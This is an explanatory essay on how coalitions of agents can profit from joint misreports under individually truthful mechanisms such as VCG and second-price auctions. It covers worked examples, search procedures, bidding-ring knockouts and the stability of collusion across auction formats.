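# Collusion among reporting agents in mechanism design

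## What a truthful mechanism promises

Mechanism design is the part of economics that studies how to write rules for collective decisions when only the people affected know the relevant facts. These people have a stake in the decision, so they may have reason to misreport what they know. For example, a government considering a new bridge needs to know what the bridge is worth to each town, but a town that will pay in proportion to its stated benefit has a reason to understate it. Similarly, the head of a company needs to know how much each division could earn with a larger budget, but a division has a reason to exaggerate if its budget grows with its stated prospects.

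Economists have known since the 1960s how to write rules under which no single agent can do better by lying than by telling the truth. Two or more agents can get around such rules by colluding, which means agreeing on what to report. The group then profits from lies that would have earned nothing for any member acting alone. Explaining how this can happen requires stating exactly what a truthful rule guarantees and to whom.

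### The designer's problem and its terms

The economist William Vickrey gave an early statement of the problem in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961). He imagined a public agency that buys the whole supply of a commodity from its producers and sells it to its users, aiming to trade the same quantities as a perfectly competitive market would. To work out those quantities, the agency needs every seller's supply curve and every buyer's demand curve. It gets these mainly from the traders, who have an incentive to understate what they would supply or buy to move the price. Vickrey proposed tying each trader's terms to the reports so that an accurate report is also the most profitable one. For each successive unit, for instance, a seller receives the price that would have prevailed had that seller stopped at that unit. Vickrey thought the scheme far too expensive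 to run, since the agency pays out more than it takes in, but later work kept the idea of making accurate reports the most profitable ones.

Some vocabulary makes the idea precise. A *mechanism* is a fixed rule that turns agents' reports into a decision and payments, and the *designer* is whoever sets the mechanism and relies on the reports. An agent's *type* is what that agent privately knows. In the simplest setting the type of agent *i* is a list vᵢ, which gives the amount of money that each possible outcome x is worth to that agent. The agent's *report* rᵢ is a list of the same form, true or false. Write r for all the reports together, f(r) for the outcome that the mechanism assigns to them, and pᵢ(r) for the *payment* that agent *i* makes (a negative payment is money received). The agent's *payoff* is value minus payment:

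payoff of *i* = vᵢ(f(r)) − pᵢ(r)

The value in this formula is always the agent's true value, whatever the agent reported. The subtraction assumes that a unit of money is worth the same to the agent under every outcome, which economists call quasilinear utility. This assumption may not hold for an agent with a tight budget.

A mechanism is *individually truthful* if no agent can gain by misreporting alone, whatever the others report. With r₋ᵢ for the reports of everyone except *i*, the condition is

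vᵢ(f(vᵢ, r₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(vᵢ, r₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(f(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ)

for every agent *i*, every true type vᵢ, every alternative report rᵢ and every r₋ᵢ. The left side is the agent's payoff from the truth and the right side the payoff from some other report. The same r₋ᵢ stands on both sides. The condition therefore compares one agent's possible reports with each other while the reports of all the rest stay where they are.

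This property has several names, including "strategyproofness" and "dominant-strategy incentive compatibility". *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* (Green and Laffont, 1979) calls it strong individual incentive compatibility. The condition is demanding because r₋ᵢ ranges over all possible reports, including foolish and dishonest ones. An agent therefore needs no opinion about whether the others are honest. A weaker condition requires only that truth be an agent's best report when the other agents are honest too.

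### The second-price auction

The best-known individually truthful mechanism is an auction for a single item. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Vickrey worked out its theory in the same 1961 article, but sellers had already used it. *Vickrey Auctions in Practice* (Lucking-Reiley, 2000) traces the format back to nineteenth-century stamp sales.

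Suppose a painting is worth 100 to Ana, 80 to Ben and 50 to Carla. If all three bid their values, Ana wins, pays 80 and has a payoff of 20. Ben and Carla pay nothing and have payoffs of zero.

Ana cannot do better with another bid. Any bid above 80 wins the painting at a price of 80, so lowering her bid to 90 saves her nothing, and a bid below 80 loses her a purchase that would have left her 20 better off. Ben can win only by bidding more than 100, and he would then pay 100 for something worth 80 to him. More generally, if the highest rival bid is m, a bidder wins by bidding above m and pays m, so the bid determines whether the bidder wins but not the price. Winning benefits the bidder exactly when the bidder's value exceeds m. A bid equal to that value wins in just those cases, and the bidder does not need to know m to make it.

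The ordinary sealed-bid auction, in which the winner pays the winning bid, lacks this property. A bidder who bids full value gains nothing by winning, so everyone bids less, and how much less depends on what the others are likely to bid. Vickrey solved the case in which N bidders draw their values independently and uniformly from the range 0 to 1. In equilibrium, each bids (N − 1)/N of their value, which is two thirds with three bidders. The seller's average revenue is the same in both auctions, (N − 1)/(N + 1), or one half with three bidders. The seller therefore loses nothing on average by asking for the truth, and the bidders don't have to estimate what their rivals will bid. When bidders differ in ways that they know about beforehand, Vickrey found, switching to the truthful auction can raise or lower the seller's revenue.

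Ben's bid does matter to somebody. It sets the price that Ana pays, while Ben's own payoff is zero at any bid that loses.

### The VCG mechanism and its yes-or-no case

The second-price rule is one instance of a method that works for almost any decision. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or *VCG mechanism*, takes its name from Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who arrived at versions of it separately. Let R₋ᵢ(x) be the sum of the values that all agents other than *i* report for outcome x. The designer first chooses the outcome x\* with the highest reported total value, that is, the x that maximises rᵢ(x) + R₋ᵢ(x). The designer then charges each agent

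pᵢ(r) = maxₓ R₋ᵢ(x) − R₋ᵢ(x\*)

The first term is the most the others could have had if the designer had ignored agent *i*. The second is what they get from the chosen outcome. Each agent thus pays the loss its report causes the others, measured by the others' own reports.

In the auction for the painting, the outcomes are the three possible owners. Without Ana, the best outcome for the others gives the painting to Ben, for a total value of 80. When Ana gets the painting, the others get 0, so she pays 80 − 0 = 80. Ben and Carla pay nothing, because Ana gets the painting with or without either of them, so their presence doesn't reduce the others' total value. The VCG payments are therefore the same as the second-price payments.

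Individual truthfulness follows in two steps. Subtract the payment from agent *i*'s true value for x\* and rearrange:

payoff of *i* = [vᵢ(x\*) + R₋ᵢ(x\*)] − maxₓ R₋ᵢ(x)

Agent *i* cannot affect the last term, which depends only on the others' reports. The agent therefore wants to maximise the term in brackets, which is the agent's true value for the outcome plus the others' reported values. The designer picks the outcome that maximises rᵢ(x) + R₋ᵢ(x), so if the agent reports rᵢ = vᵢ, the designer maximises the term in brackets. No other report can do better, although some may do equally well.

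The argument still works if the last term is replaced by any other amount that does not depend on agent *i*'s report. The resulting rules are called Groves mechanisms. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, considered a conglomerate whose head allocates resources using messages from division managers, each of whom might benefit their own division by lying. Under Groves's pay rule, a manager receives the division's own profit plus the profit that the head expects from all the other divisions, and pays a constant charge. The manager then has a stake in the whole company's result and wants the head to be well informed. Groves proved the weaker kind of result, that accurate messages are best for each manager when the other managers also play their part. For public projects of the kind that Green and Laffont study, truthful reporting is best whatever the other agents report. Green and Laffont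 had also shown in earlier work that, in their setting, any individually truthful rule that always takes the efficient decision must be a Groves mechanism. A designer who wants both properties must therefore accept any weakness that all Groves mechanisms share.

When the decision is whether to carry out a single public project, the VCG mechanism becomes the *pivotal mechanism*, which Clarke introduced in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (1971). Each agent reports the project's value to them minus their assigned share of its cost, so a report may be negative. The project goes ahead if the reports add up to zero or more. Let S₋ᵢ be the sum of all reports except agent *i*'s. If S₋ᵢ alone would have led to the same decision, agent *i* pays no tax. If agent *i*'s report changes the decision, the agent is pivotal and pays a tax of |S₋ᵢ|, the net amount the others lose from the change.

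A proposed street lamp would benefit one resident by 6 and harm the neighbours by a total of 4. The resident reports 6, the lamp is built, and the resident pays a tax of 4, for a net gain of 2. If the lamp were worth only 3 to the resident, falsely reporting 5 would still get it built, but the resident would pay 4 for a benefit of 3. One person's exaggeration changes the outcome only when the tax exceeds what the change is worth to that person.

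### What the guarantee leaves out

A *coalition* is a group of agents that chooses its reports together. A *joint misreport* is a coalition's set of reports when at least one of them is false. Members may also make *side payments*, which are money or other value that they pass to one another outside the mechanism. If member *i* receives a net amount sᵢ from the other members, its payoff becomes vᵢ(f(r)) − pᵢ(r) + sᵢ, and the amounts sᵢ add up to zero across the coalition. When a joint misreport helps one member and hurts another, side payments let the first compensate the second, who would otherwise have to be willing to bear the loss. The stronger definitions of truthfulness differ largely in whether they allow for side payments.

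Individual truthfulness does not protect against collusion, because the formula changes only one report at a time. Two agents can move from the truth to a joint misreport in two steps. When the first agent switches to a lie, individual truthfulness guarantees that the first agent does not gain, but it does not limit how much the second agent may gain. When the second agent then lies too, the second agent does not gain from that step, but the first may. If each agent gains more from the other's lie than it loses from its own, both end up better off than if they had been honest, even though every inequality in the definition still holds.

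Vickrey saw in 1961 that a mechanism could give each trader a reason to report truthfully and still be open to collusion. He wrote that his marketing scheme would lead traders to report correctly "individually at least", because traders who felt confident that the price would land in a narrow range had a "community of interest" in distorting the parts of their supply or demand curves outside it. A seller who did so would raise the payments to other sellers without gaining from the distortion personally. The quantities traded would still be right, he argued, so the cost would fall on the marketing agency's budget. For the second-price auction, he explicitly assumed no collusion when he concluded that bidders should bid their full value. He also described how the top bidder and the official running the sale could show the top bid to the second bidder and offer a bribe, bringing the price down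 to the third-highest bid. He conceded that such corruption would be a serious disadvantage of the method if nobody could prevent it.

Clarke also recognised the danger but thought it was small. The pivotal mechanism tends to collect more money than the project costs, and Clarke noted that participants might agree on "mutually advantageous demand schedules" to reduce the excess. Under some simplifying assumptions, he estimated that the whole excess would be at most 0.05 per cent of the project's cost when there are more than ten participants and the prices assigned to them are off by ten per cent on average. Few people would organise a conspiracy to save so little. But the estimate covers only agreements that reduce the excess while keeping the project at its optimal size. An agreement to change the decision itself can be worth much more to those who want the project badly.

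Green and Laffont list Groves with Vickrey among those who soon realised that coalitions can manipulate these mechanisms, but Groves is a less clear case. His 1973 article deals with the problem mainly by assuming that each manager chooses a strategy independently and that managers communicate with the head but never directly with each other. Both assumptions are reasonable for a first theorem, though few companies fit either one.

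Early writers had noticed the gap, but whether a better payment rule could close it was not settled until the later 1970s. Bennett and Conn (1977), in *The group incentive properties of mechanisms for the provision of public goods*, examined how the public-project mechanisms perform against groups. Green and Laffont credit them with an independent proof of the basic negative result that no mechanism that always takes the efficient decision on a public project can make truthful reporting the best policy for every possible coalition. Green and Laffont add that a designer who knows beforehand exactly which agents will act together can still get truthful reports by treating each group as a single agent and applying the same payment rule to the groups.

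## How to find a joint misreport that pays

Green and Laffont's negative result leaves open which coalition can profit and what lie it should tell. To find out for a particular scheme, the designer can treat a group of agents as a single agent and compare the group's possible reports, just as they would compare one person's possible reports to check individual truthfulness.

### The search procedure

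Write C for the coalition. Its payoff is the sum of its members' payoffs:

payoff of C = Σ [vᵢ(f(r)) − pᵢ(r)], summed over the members *i* of C

Side payments do not appear in the sum because they add up to zero inside the coalition. Chen, Micali and Valiant, in *Robustly Leveraging Collusion in Combinatorial Auctions*, also assume that a rational coalition maximises this sum. They argue that members may have unequal bargaining power and split the proceeds unequally, but that a coalition never has a good reason to limit the money coming in.

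The search runs as follows.

1. Choose a coalition, assign true values to all the agents, and fix the reports of everyone outside the coalition. It is easiest to start with honest outsiders.
2. Add up the members' payoffs when all of them report truthfully.
3. Go through the members' possible joint reports, leaving the outsiders' reports as they are, and find the highest total payoff.
4. Subtract the truthful total from the highest total. If the difference is positive, the coalition has a joint misreport that pays.
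5. Compare each member's payoff with what that member had under the truth. Members who lose need compensation from members who gain.

A positive difference in step 4 means the gains exceed the losses, so the members who gain can compensate those who lose. If members cannot pay one another, the designer can disregard joint misreports that leave any member worse off. The search still finds every other profitable joint misreport, because one that helps some members and hurts none also raises the total.

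If members can hand items to one another after a sale, the coalition should adjust Step 3 to value each item at what it is worth to the member who ends up with it, regardless of who won it. *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* (Kudva, Dowling and Aswani, 2025) assumes that colluders can do this, make side payments and see all the bids.

Checking every joint misreport can take a long time. Ten agents can form 1,013 different coalitions of two or more, and a pair whose members each have 100 possible reports has 10,000 joint reports to try. *Honor Among Thieves* (Bachrach, 2010) shows how to compute the best collusion quickly when the designer sells several identical items through the VCG mechanism. *Collusion in VCG Path Procurement Auctions* (Bachrach, Key and Zadimoghaddam) studies a buyer who needs a connected route through a network whose links belong to different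 owners. It proves that computing a coalition's gain in this setting is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every instance quickly. But a designer needs only one profitable joint misreport to show that a mechanism is open to collusion, and can often find one by working through small examples by hand.

### A loser who steps back

A seller runs a second-price auction for one item, and three bidders value it at 100, 80 and 30. If all of them bid honestly, the first bidder wins, pays 80 and has a payoff of 20.

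If the first two bidders form a coalition and report truthfully, their total payoff is 20. The third bidder's bid of 30 stays fixed, so neither member can win for less than 30, and their total payoff cannot exceed 100 − 30 = 70. They reach 70 if the first bidder bids 100 and the second bids 0. The gain of 50 comes entirely out of the seller's revenue. The second bidder would have lost the auction anyway, so that bidder is no worse off for lying, but benefits only if the first bidder hands over part of the 50, which the second bidder may not be able to count on.

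The same search for the other possible coalitions gives different answers.

| Coalition | Truthful total | Best total | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 20 | 70 | The second reports 0, and the price falls to 30 |
| First and third | 20 | 20 | The second bidder's 80 still sets the price |
| Second and third | 0 | 0 | Winning would cost 100 |
| All three | 20 | 100 | The second and third report 0, and the price falls to 0 |

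A coalition profits in this auction only if it includes the winner and everyone whose bid holds the price up. With values of 100, 80 and 80, no pair can gain, but all three together can lower the price from 80 to 0. A designer who checks only pairs would miss this joint misreport.

Auction theorists call such a coalition a ring. Graham and Marshall (1987), who studied rings at second-price and English auctions, pointed out that nearly all theoretical work assumed that bidders act separately, although allegations of collusion were widespread. In the example, the ring's only harm is the lost revenue, since the item still goes to the person who values it most. But Chen and Micali (2012) show in *Collusive dominant-strategy truthfulness* that collusion combined with wrong beliefs can also cause a dramatic loss of efficiency, even when the seller has a single good.

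Collusion can also reduce efficiency when there are several items. Suppose a seller has two identical items and four bidders want one each, at values of 10, 9, 8 and 1. Under the VCG mechanism, the two highest bidders win and each pays the third-highest bid. With honest bids the price is 8, and the top two bidders have payoffs of 2 and 1. If the second bidder reports 0, the items go to the bidders with values of 10 and 8, at a price of 1. The first bidder's payoff rises from 2 to 9 and the second's falls from 1 to 0, so the lie benefits both only if the first pays the second more than 1. Total value falls from 19 to 18 because an outsider who values the item at 8 wins it in place of the bidder who values it at 9.

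Kudva and colleagues prove that this pattern is typical when each bidder wants one of several identical items. The colluders do best when each bids either their true value or 0. They never win more items than they would have won honestly, outsiders never do worse, and neither total value nor revenue ever rises. In their simulations with 110 bidders, ten items and 90 per cent of the bidders colluding, the seller's revenue fell to 49 per cent of the honest level when values followed a uniform distribution and to 39 per cent when they followed an exponential one. Total value is less vulnerable than revenue. When all bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution, adding as many honest bidders as there are colluders brings the expected total value back to at least what the original bidders could have achieved honestly, so the loss of value is serious only when the coalition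 is large.

*A Cooperative Approach to Collusion in Auctions* (Bachrach, Zadimoghaddam and Key, 2011) gives a neater method for bidders who each want several items, provided each further item is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. The coalition works out how many items its members would win by reporting honestly. It then pools the members' values for successive items and sorts them from highest to lowest. One member reports that many values from the top of the list, and everyone else in the coalition reports 0.

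For example, a seller has three identical items. Ana values a first item at 10 and a second at 6, Ben values them at 9 and 5, and an outsider values three successive items at 7, 3 and 1. Under honest reports, each of them wins one item. Ana pays 5 and Ben pays 6, the value that each one's purchase denies to the other bidders. Their total payoff is 19 − 11 = 8. Under the scheme, Ana reports 10 and 9, Ben reports 0, and Ana wins two items. She pays only 4, because her purchases now displace only the outsider's bids of 3 and 1. After she passes one item to Ben, the pair's total payoff is 19 − 4 = 15. The outsider's payment also drops, from 6 to 0, and the seller's revenue falls from 17 to 4. Each person ends up with the same number of items as under honest reports, so a designer who checked only the final allocation would not detect the collusion.

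### Supporters who exaggerate together

A coalition can also profit by overstating its values. In Green and Laffont's example with the pivotal mechanism, one opponent values a public project at −3 and two supporters value it at +1 each, all net of their shares of the cost. The honest reports add up to −1, so the designer rejects the project, and the supporters neither pay nor receive anything.

Now each supporter reports +3. The reports add up to 3, so the project goes ahead. A supporter owes tax only if their report changes the decision. If one supporter's report is left out, the other two add up to −3 + 3 = 0, which is just enough for approval, so neither supporter owes tax. Each supporter gains 1, and the opponent loses 3. Since both supporters gain, they need no side payments.

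Neither supporter could have gained by misreporting without the other, because one supporter acting alone would have to report at least +2 to get the project approved, and would then pay a tax of 2 for a benefit of 1.

The supporters must also exaggerate by enough. If both report the same amount a, the project passes once a reaches 1.5. Each supporter then pays a tax of 3 − a, which falls to zero when a reaches 3. Between 1.5 and 3, each supporter's payoff is therefore 1 − (3 − a), or a − 2. Reports of 1.6 would pass the project but leave each supporter 0.4 worse off than reporting truthfully. The joint misreport makes them better off only if a is above 2, and each supporter's gain reaches its maximum of 1 when a is 3 or more.

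The supporters therefore need some idea of how strongly the opponent feels. If the opponent reports −5 instead of −3, the project still passes with reports of +3, but each supporter's report now changes the decision, so each pays a tax of 2 for something worth 1. Reports of +5 would have avoided the tax but exposed the supporters to a bigger loss against a still stronger opponent. If each supporter reports +a and the opponent reports −m, the project passes whenever 2a is at least m, and each supporter pays m − a when that is positive. The tax can be as high as a.

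How far should a coalition exaggerate if it can only guess at the other reports? Green and Laffont show that every member should give the same report, even when their true values differ. In a large population, that report should be close to the coalition's whole true value, which they call V. A simplified version of the calculation shows why. Let each of n members report w, and suppose that all totals of the outsiders' reports near the point of decision are about equally likely. Compared with reports of 0, the coalition then carries the project over an extra range of length nw, which is worth V × nw. Over the last stretch of that range, of length w, every member is pivotal and pays a tax that rises from 0 to w. The taxes cost the n members n × w²/2 altogether. The difference

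V × nw − n × w²/2

is largest at w = V. With one member this is simply the truth. With two members who each value the project at 1, each should report 2, and with ten such members each should report 10.

Since all members give the same report, either all of them are taxed or none are, so members with identical values don't need to compensate one another. The formula is hard to use for people who have not talked, because each must know how many others are colluding before working out what to report.

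### Two losers who win for nothing

In the third case the VCG mechanism allocates two different items. One bidder values the pair at 10 and a single item at 0. Two other bidders each want one item and value it at 1. With honest reports the first bidder gets both items, for a total value of 10, and pays the total value the other two forgo, so revenue is 2.

If the two small bidders each report 10, serving them appears to be worth 20, so the designer gives each an item. If one of them were absent, the others could get a reported value of at most 10. When that bidder takes part, the others still get 10, because the other small bidder reported 10. Each small bidder therefore pays 10 − 10 = 0. The pair's total payoff rises from 0 to 2, while total value falls from 10 to 2 and revenue falls from 2 to 0.

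*The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2006) illustrates the pattern with two spectrum licences. One bidder is willing to pay $2 billion for both together and nothing for one, while two others value a single licence at $0.5 billion each. These two lose if they bid truthfully, but if each bids $2 billion, both win and pay nothing. Ausubel and Milgrom stress that it is unusual for even losing bidders to be able to profit by colluding. In a single-item auction, losers who collude without the winner gain nothing, as the table above shows for the bidders with values of 80 and 30.

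A coalition can be a single person. Ausubel and Milgrom replace the two small bidders with one bidder who values one licence at $0.5 billion and the pair at $1 billion. This bidder enters the auction under two names, bids $2 billion under each, and wins both licences for nothing. If a designer cannot tell who is behind each report, the number of accounts is a poor guide to how many people would have to agree on a lie.

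The damage can be arbitrarily large relative to the colluders' gain. If the first bidder's offer were 1,000, the two small bidders could each report 1,000 and destroy 998 of value to gain 2 between them. Chen and colleagues credit Ausubel and Milgrom with showing that two well-informed colluders can drive both total value and revenue to zero under the VCG mechanism. The colluders need to be well informed because a joint misreport can also lose them money. If they had each reported 6 against an offer of 10, they would have won and paid 4 each for something worth 1. Without side payments, both must report more than 9 for each to gain. With side payments, the misreport is profitable as long as their shortfalls from 10 add up to less than 2. For instance, reports of 10 and 8.5 leave the pair 0.5 better off in total.

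Suppliers can also collude against a buyer. *Exploiting Weak Supermodularity for Coalition-Proof Mechanisms* (2018) describes an operator who needs 800 megawatts of power. One large supplier can provide all of it at a cost of $600, and two smaller suppliers can each provide half at a cost of slightly over $300. If everyone reports honestly, the large supplier wins the contract and is paid slightly over $600. If the small suppliers both claim a cost of zero, they win and the operator pays them $600 each. The operator's bill roughly doubles, and the power costs slightly more to produce. Bachrach and colleagues note that a coalition can extract any price in a network where every route uses at least one of its links, because the buyer has no alternative to compare the price with.

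The misreport in the two-item auction depends on the first bidder wanting both items or neither. Suppose instead that this bidder values each item at 5 and both together at 10. If the two small bidders again report 10 each, they win, but each now pays 5. Without one of them, the remaining bidders would get a total reported value of 10 + 5 = 15, and with both present those same bidders get 10. Together, the small bidders pay 10 for items worth 2 to them.

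Ausubel and Milgrom formalize this observation by proving that no coalition of losing bidders can profit from a joint misreport under the VCG mechanism when the items are substitutes for every bidder. Items are substitutes for a bidder if a rise in the price of one never reduces the bidder's demand for another. The coalition can't profit because each item it takes makes the remaining items at least as valuable as before to bidders outside the coalition. Each losing bidder who joins the lie therefore pays at least as much as they would have paid for the same items by lying alone, which is already at least what the items are worth to them.

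The theorem also has a converse. Suppose that there is one unit of each item and that bidders may have any additive values, meaning that a set of items is worth the sum of the values of the items in it. If even one bidder might have values that violate the substitutes condition, there are values for the others at which losers can profit by misreporting together. This is a problem for sellers of items that are worth more in combination, since such items are the main reason to allow package bids. The substitutes condition also protects only against coalitions of losers. A single item always satisfies it, yet the bidder who values the painting at 80 can still bid less in exchange for a share of the winner's savings.

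### Why the payment rule leaves the opening

All these lies work by changing somebody else's payment. If two reports by the same agent led to the same decision but different payments, the agent would always send the one with the lower payment, even when the other was true. So in an individually truthful mechanism, an agent's payment cannot depend on its own report once the decision is fixed. If the payment still varies, it must depend on other agents' reports, and they can lower it by lying.

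Agent *i*'s VCG payment is the value the others could have had without *i*, minus the value they report getting from the chosen outcome. A partner who understates its value can lower the first amount. In the auction with values of 100, 80 and 30, that amount falls from 80 to 30 if the second bidder drops out. A partner who exaggerates raises the second amount. In the two-item auction, when one small bidder reports a value of 10 instead of 1, the other's payment falls from 9 to 0. The supporters of the public project also cut each other's tax from 2 to 0 by exaggerating.

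For each lie, the table shows the payoffs as the members start lying one at a time. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the member who lies first, and the second is the partner's.

| Case | Both honest | First member lies | Both lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | 0, 20 | 0, 70 | Not needed |
| Public project | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Two-item auction | 0, 0 | −8, 1 | 1, 1 |

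Individual truthfulness means that no agent gains by switching its own report to a lie. In the two-item auction, the first agent to lie loses 8, and its partner gains 1. When the partner then lies too, the first agent gains 9 and the partner's payoff doesn't change, so each ends up 1 ahead. A designer who tested the reports one at a time would conclude that nobody had a reason to lie.

The designer can begin the search more quickly by asking, for each agent, whose reports enter that agent's payment and whether those people could move it in the agent's favour at little cost to themselves. People who expect to lose can often understate their values at no cost, and people who want the same outcome can vouch for one another.

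A posted price, a take-it-or-leave-it offer that does not depend on anyone's report, removes this opportunity but may leave another if reports still affect who gets served. Suppose a seller offers one item at a price of 50 and draws lots among those who accept. Two colluders value it at 100 and 10, and an outsider values it at 60. If everyone is honest, the first colluder and the outsider accept, and the coalition has an even chance of gaining 50, worth 25 on average. If the second colluder also accepts and promises to give the first the item if he wins it, the coalition wins two times in three and gains about 33 on average. Kudva and colleagues find that colluders facing posted prices with limited supply do best by overbidding in this way. The seller's revenue stays the same, and outsiders lose. If there are enough items for everyone who accepts the price, no lottery is needed and the false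 acceptance gains nothing.

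## How to judge whether a coalition can form and hold

Agents who could gain from a joint misreport still have to coordinate it. They must find one another, learn enough about each other's types to choose the right lie, agree on how to divide the gain, and keep to the agreement when one of them could profit by breaking it. Some schemes make all of this easy. In others, finding one another is so awkward that agents won't try even for a large gain, at least until they have an easier way to communicate.

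### Finding partners

Bidders in a saleroom can see who their rivals are, and they can form a ring with very little preparation. *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions* (Graham and Marshall, 1987) draws on interviews with regular ring members and with auctioneers who fight them. (In an English auction, the price rises until one bidder is left.) Strangers at a local estate sale get talking, learn which items the others want, and agree not to bid against each other. Established rings invite anyone they expect to be a serious competitor, and two rings that turn up at the same auction always merge. One retired auctioneer claimed that in 40 years he had never attended an auction without a ring, though this is hard to check.

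Reviewers at large computer science conferences used to have no meeting place for finding partners to collude with. They bid on submissions by stating which ones they would like to review, and software assigns papers based on these bids and a measure of each reviewer's expertise. Many reviewers have also submitted papers of their own. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes public posts on WhatsApp, Telegram and X in which reviewers offer strangers a deal where each bids on the other's paper and gives it a high score if assigned to review it. Earlier research on this kind of collusion assumed an existing group of colleagues who trusted each other. Strangers also have no formal conflict of interest, so no automatic check prevents them from being assigned each other's papers.

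Open recruitment makes it easier to find a partner because one post can reach many people. In Xing and Brian's model, n people read the post and each replies with probability λ, so the chance of at least one reply is 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. If one person in a hundred replies, a reviewer who asks five people finds a partner about 5 per cent of the time. With the same effort, a reviewer whose post reaches 500 people finds one about 99 per cent of the time.

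The poster still has to trust whoever answers. To arrange the exchange, one of the two must first send the number of their submission, which reveals who they are and what they intend. Let L be the loss if the other person reports them, W the value of a lasting partnership with a genuine colluder, and q the chance that the person is genuine. Sending the number is worthwhile if qW is at least (1 − q)L, or

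q ≥ L / (W + L)

If a partnership is worth three times the loss from a report, the poster can go ahead even when only one respondent in four is genuine. This helps explain why people send incriminating details to strangers. But the posts that Xing and Brian reproduce come from three threads, so they show that people recruit this way but not how many partnerships follow.

### Learning types and dividing the gain

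Colluders usually know their own values but have to guess everyone else's. In the auction with values of 100, 80 and 30, if the first two bidders form a ring, they must decide which of them should bid and how much to pay the other for staying out. They can't settle this by simply asking each other's values. If compensation rises with a member's stated value, everyone has a reason to overstate it, and everyone will also overstate it if the ring gives the item free to the member who claims the highest value.

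In Graham and Marshall's solution, the ring holds its own auction beforehand, known in the trade as a knockout. This requires a banker from outside the ring.

1. The banker pays every member the same fixed sum.
2. Each member gives the banker a sealed bid.
3. The highest bidder goes to the main auction and bids that amount. The others bid nothing.
4. If the ring's bidder wins, they pay the seller the price set at the main auction. If the second-highest bid in the knockout was above that price, they pay the banker the difference.

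In the example, the winner pays 30 to the seller and 50 to the banker. The total of 80 is what the item would have cost if everyone had bid honestly, so the winner's only benefit from the ring is the fixed sum. As in a second-price auction, each member does best by being honest with the ring, whatever the other members do. The banker sets the fixed sum by dividing the estimated average takings by the number of members, which requires knowing how values are distributed but not any particular member's value. The banker loses money at some auctions but breaks even on average.

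Ignorance among the members therefore does not protect the seller in a second-price auction, provided the ring can find such a banker. Jacques Crémer's *Manipulations by Coalitions under Asymmetric Information* (1996) studies the same problem for Groves mechanisms in general. A coalition may find it harder to agree when the decision is about a public project. Suppose two supporters value the project at 1 and 3. By the large-population rule in the previous section, each should report their combined value of 4. But each pays their own tax, and the same calculation for a single member shows that each does best when both report twice that member's own value. The first supporter wants both to report 2, and the second wants both to report 6. If they set the figure by adding up what each says the project is worth, the first will understate and the second will overstate, and no pair of claims satisfies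 both. They need a payment rule of their own to get honest answers, and a designer can sometimes write contracts that exploit this need.

Graham and Marshall find that, for any reserve price (the lowest price the seller will accept), each member's expected gain rises with the size of the ring, which explains the open invitations. Sellers respond by raising the reserve. If values are uniform between 0 and 1 and the item is worth nothing to the seller, the best reserve against honest bidders is 0.5. Against a ring of all the bidders, their formula gives 0.58 for two members and 0.79 for ten. With fewer than five bidders, the higher reserve leaves the members worse off than if they had all bid honestly and faced the lower one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because colluding still increases their expected gain once the seller has fixed the reserve.

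When a ring shares its gains equally, bidders much weaker than the other members may join just to collect. Rings deal with this by holding several knockouts in succession, with fewer members each time. Suppose four members value an item at 10, 7, 6 and 2 more than the ring paid for it. All four share the first 2 equally. The top three share the next 4, the top two share the next 1, and the top member keeps the last 3. They end up with about 5.33, 2.33, 1.83 and 0.50. Each share equals the member's Shapley value, the average amount by which that member's arrival raises the group's total across every order in which the members could join.

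A bidding ring gains much less from colluding if its members cannot make side payments to one another. *Bidding Rings* (McAfee and McMillan, 1992) shows that, for a broad class of value distributions, such a ring can do no better than have every member whose value exceeds the reserve price bid exactly that price, with the winner chosen at random. A member with a high value could prove it only by bidding more, and the extra money would go to the seller.

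| Members | Total payoff if they compete | Ring without payments | Ring with payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

Even without payments, the ring does much better than competing bidders would. But the item often goes to a member who doesn't value it most, and this waste grows with the size of the ring.

Laboratory evidence also suggests that being able to pay each other greatly helps bidders collude. In *Collusion through Communication in Auctions*, Agranov and Yariv let some groups of bidders talk and let others talk and pay each other, but no one could make a binding promise. Talk alone lowered prices modestly. When bidders could also exchange money, more than 70 per cent of the auctions ended near the minimum price.

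### Keeping members to the agreement

Once the ring has chosen its bidder, the other members must stay out, and the auction format affects whether they are tempted to cheat. In the second-price auction with values of 100, 80 and 30, the designated winner bids 100. If the second bidder breaks the promise to bid 0, they would have to pay 100 to win something worth 80 to them. The high bid that deters cheating costs the designated winner nothing extra, because the outsider's bid of 30 sets the price. In an English auction, the designated winner can also see cheating during the bidding and outbid the cheat.

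In a first-price auction the winner pays their own bid, so the ring gains only if its designated winner bids low. If the winner bids 31, just enough to beat the outsider, their payoff is 69. But the second bidder could then bid 32 and make 48, so the ring must pay them at least 48 to stay out, which leaves the winner with at most 21. Without the ring, the winner would have had to bid about 80 and would have made about 20, so the payment uses up nearly all the gain from colluding. If a third member values the item at 70, they could make 38 by bidding 32, and the winner's 69 would not cover payments to both.

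*Collusion and the Choice of Auction* (Robinson, 1985) shows that bidding rings are stable in open ascending auctions but not in first-price sealed auctions, where the high bidder pays their bid. Robinson suggests that this may help explain why sellers use first-price sealed auctions so often. Graham and Marshall report that the first-price rings they knew of in the United States always included every bidder and seemed "rather unstable". Marshall and Marx, in *Bidder collusion*, add that a ring can earn less in a first-price auction if a member can bid under someone else's name, but that this does not change the paper's results for second-price auctions.

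Even so, a seller shouldn't rely too heavily on the auction format. Agranov and Yariv found that talk and payments among bidders had similar effects across formats, even though the bidders could not make binding agreements. They also found that collusion was generally lower when the same bidders met repeatedly, which is surprising because repetition lets bidders punish cheating.

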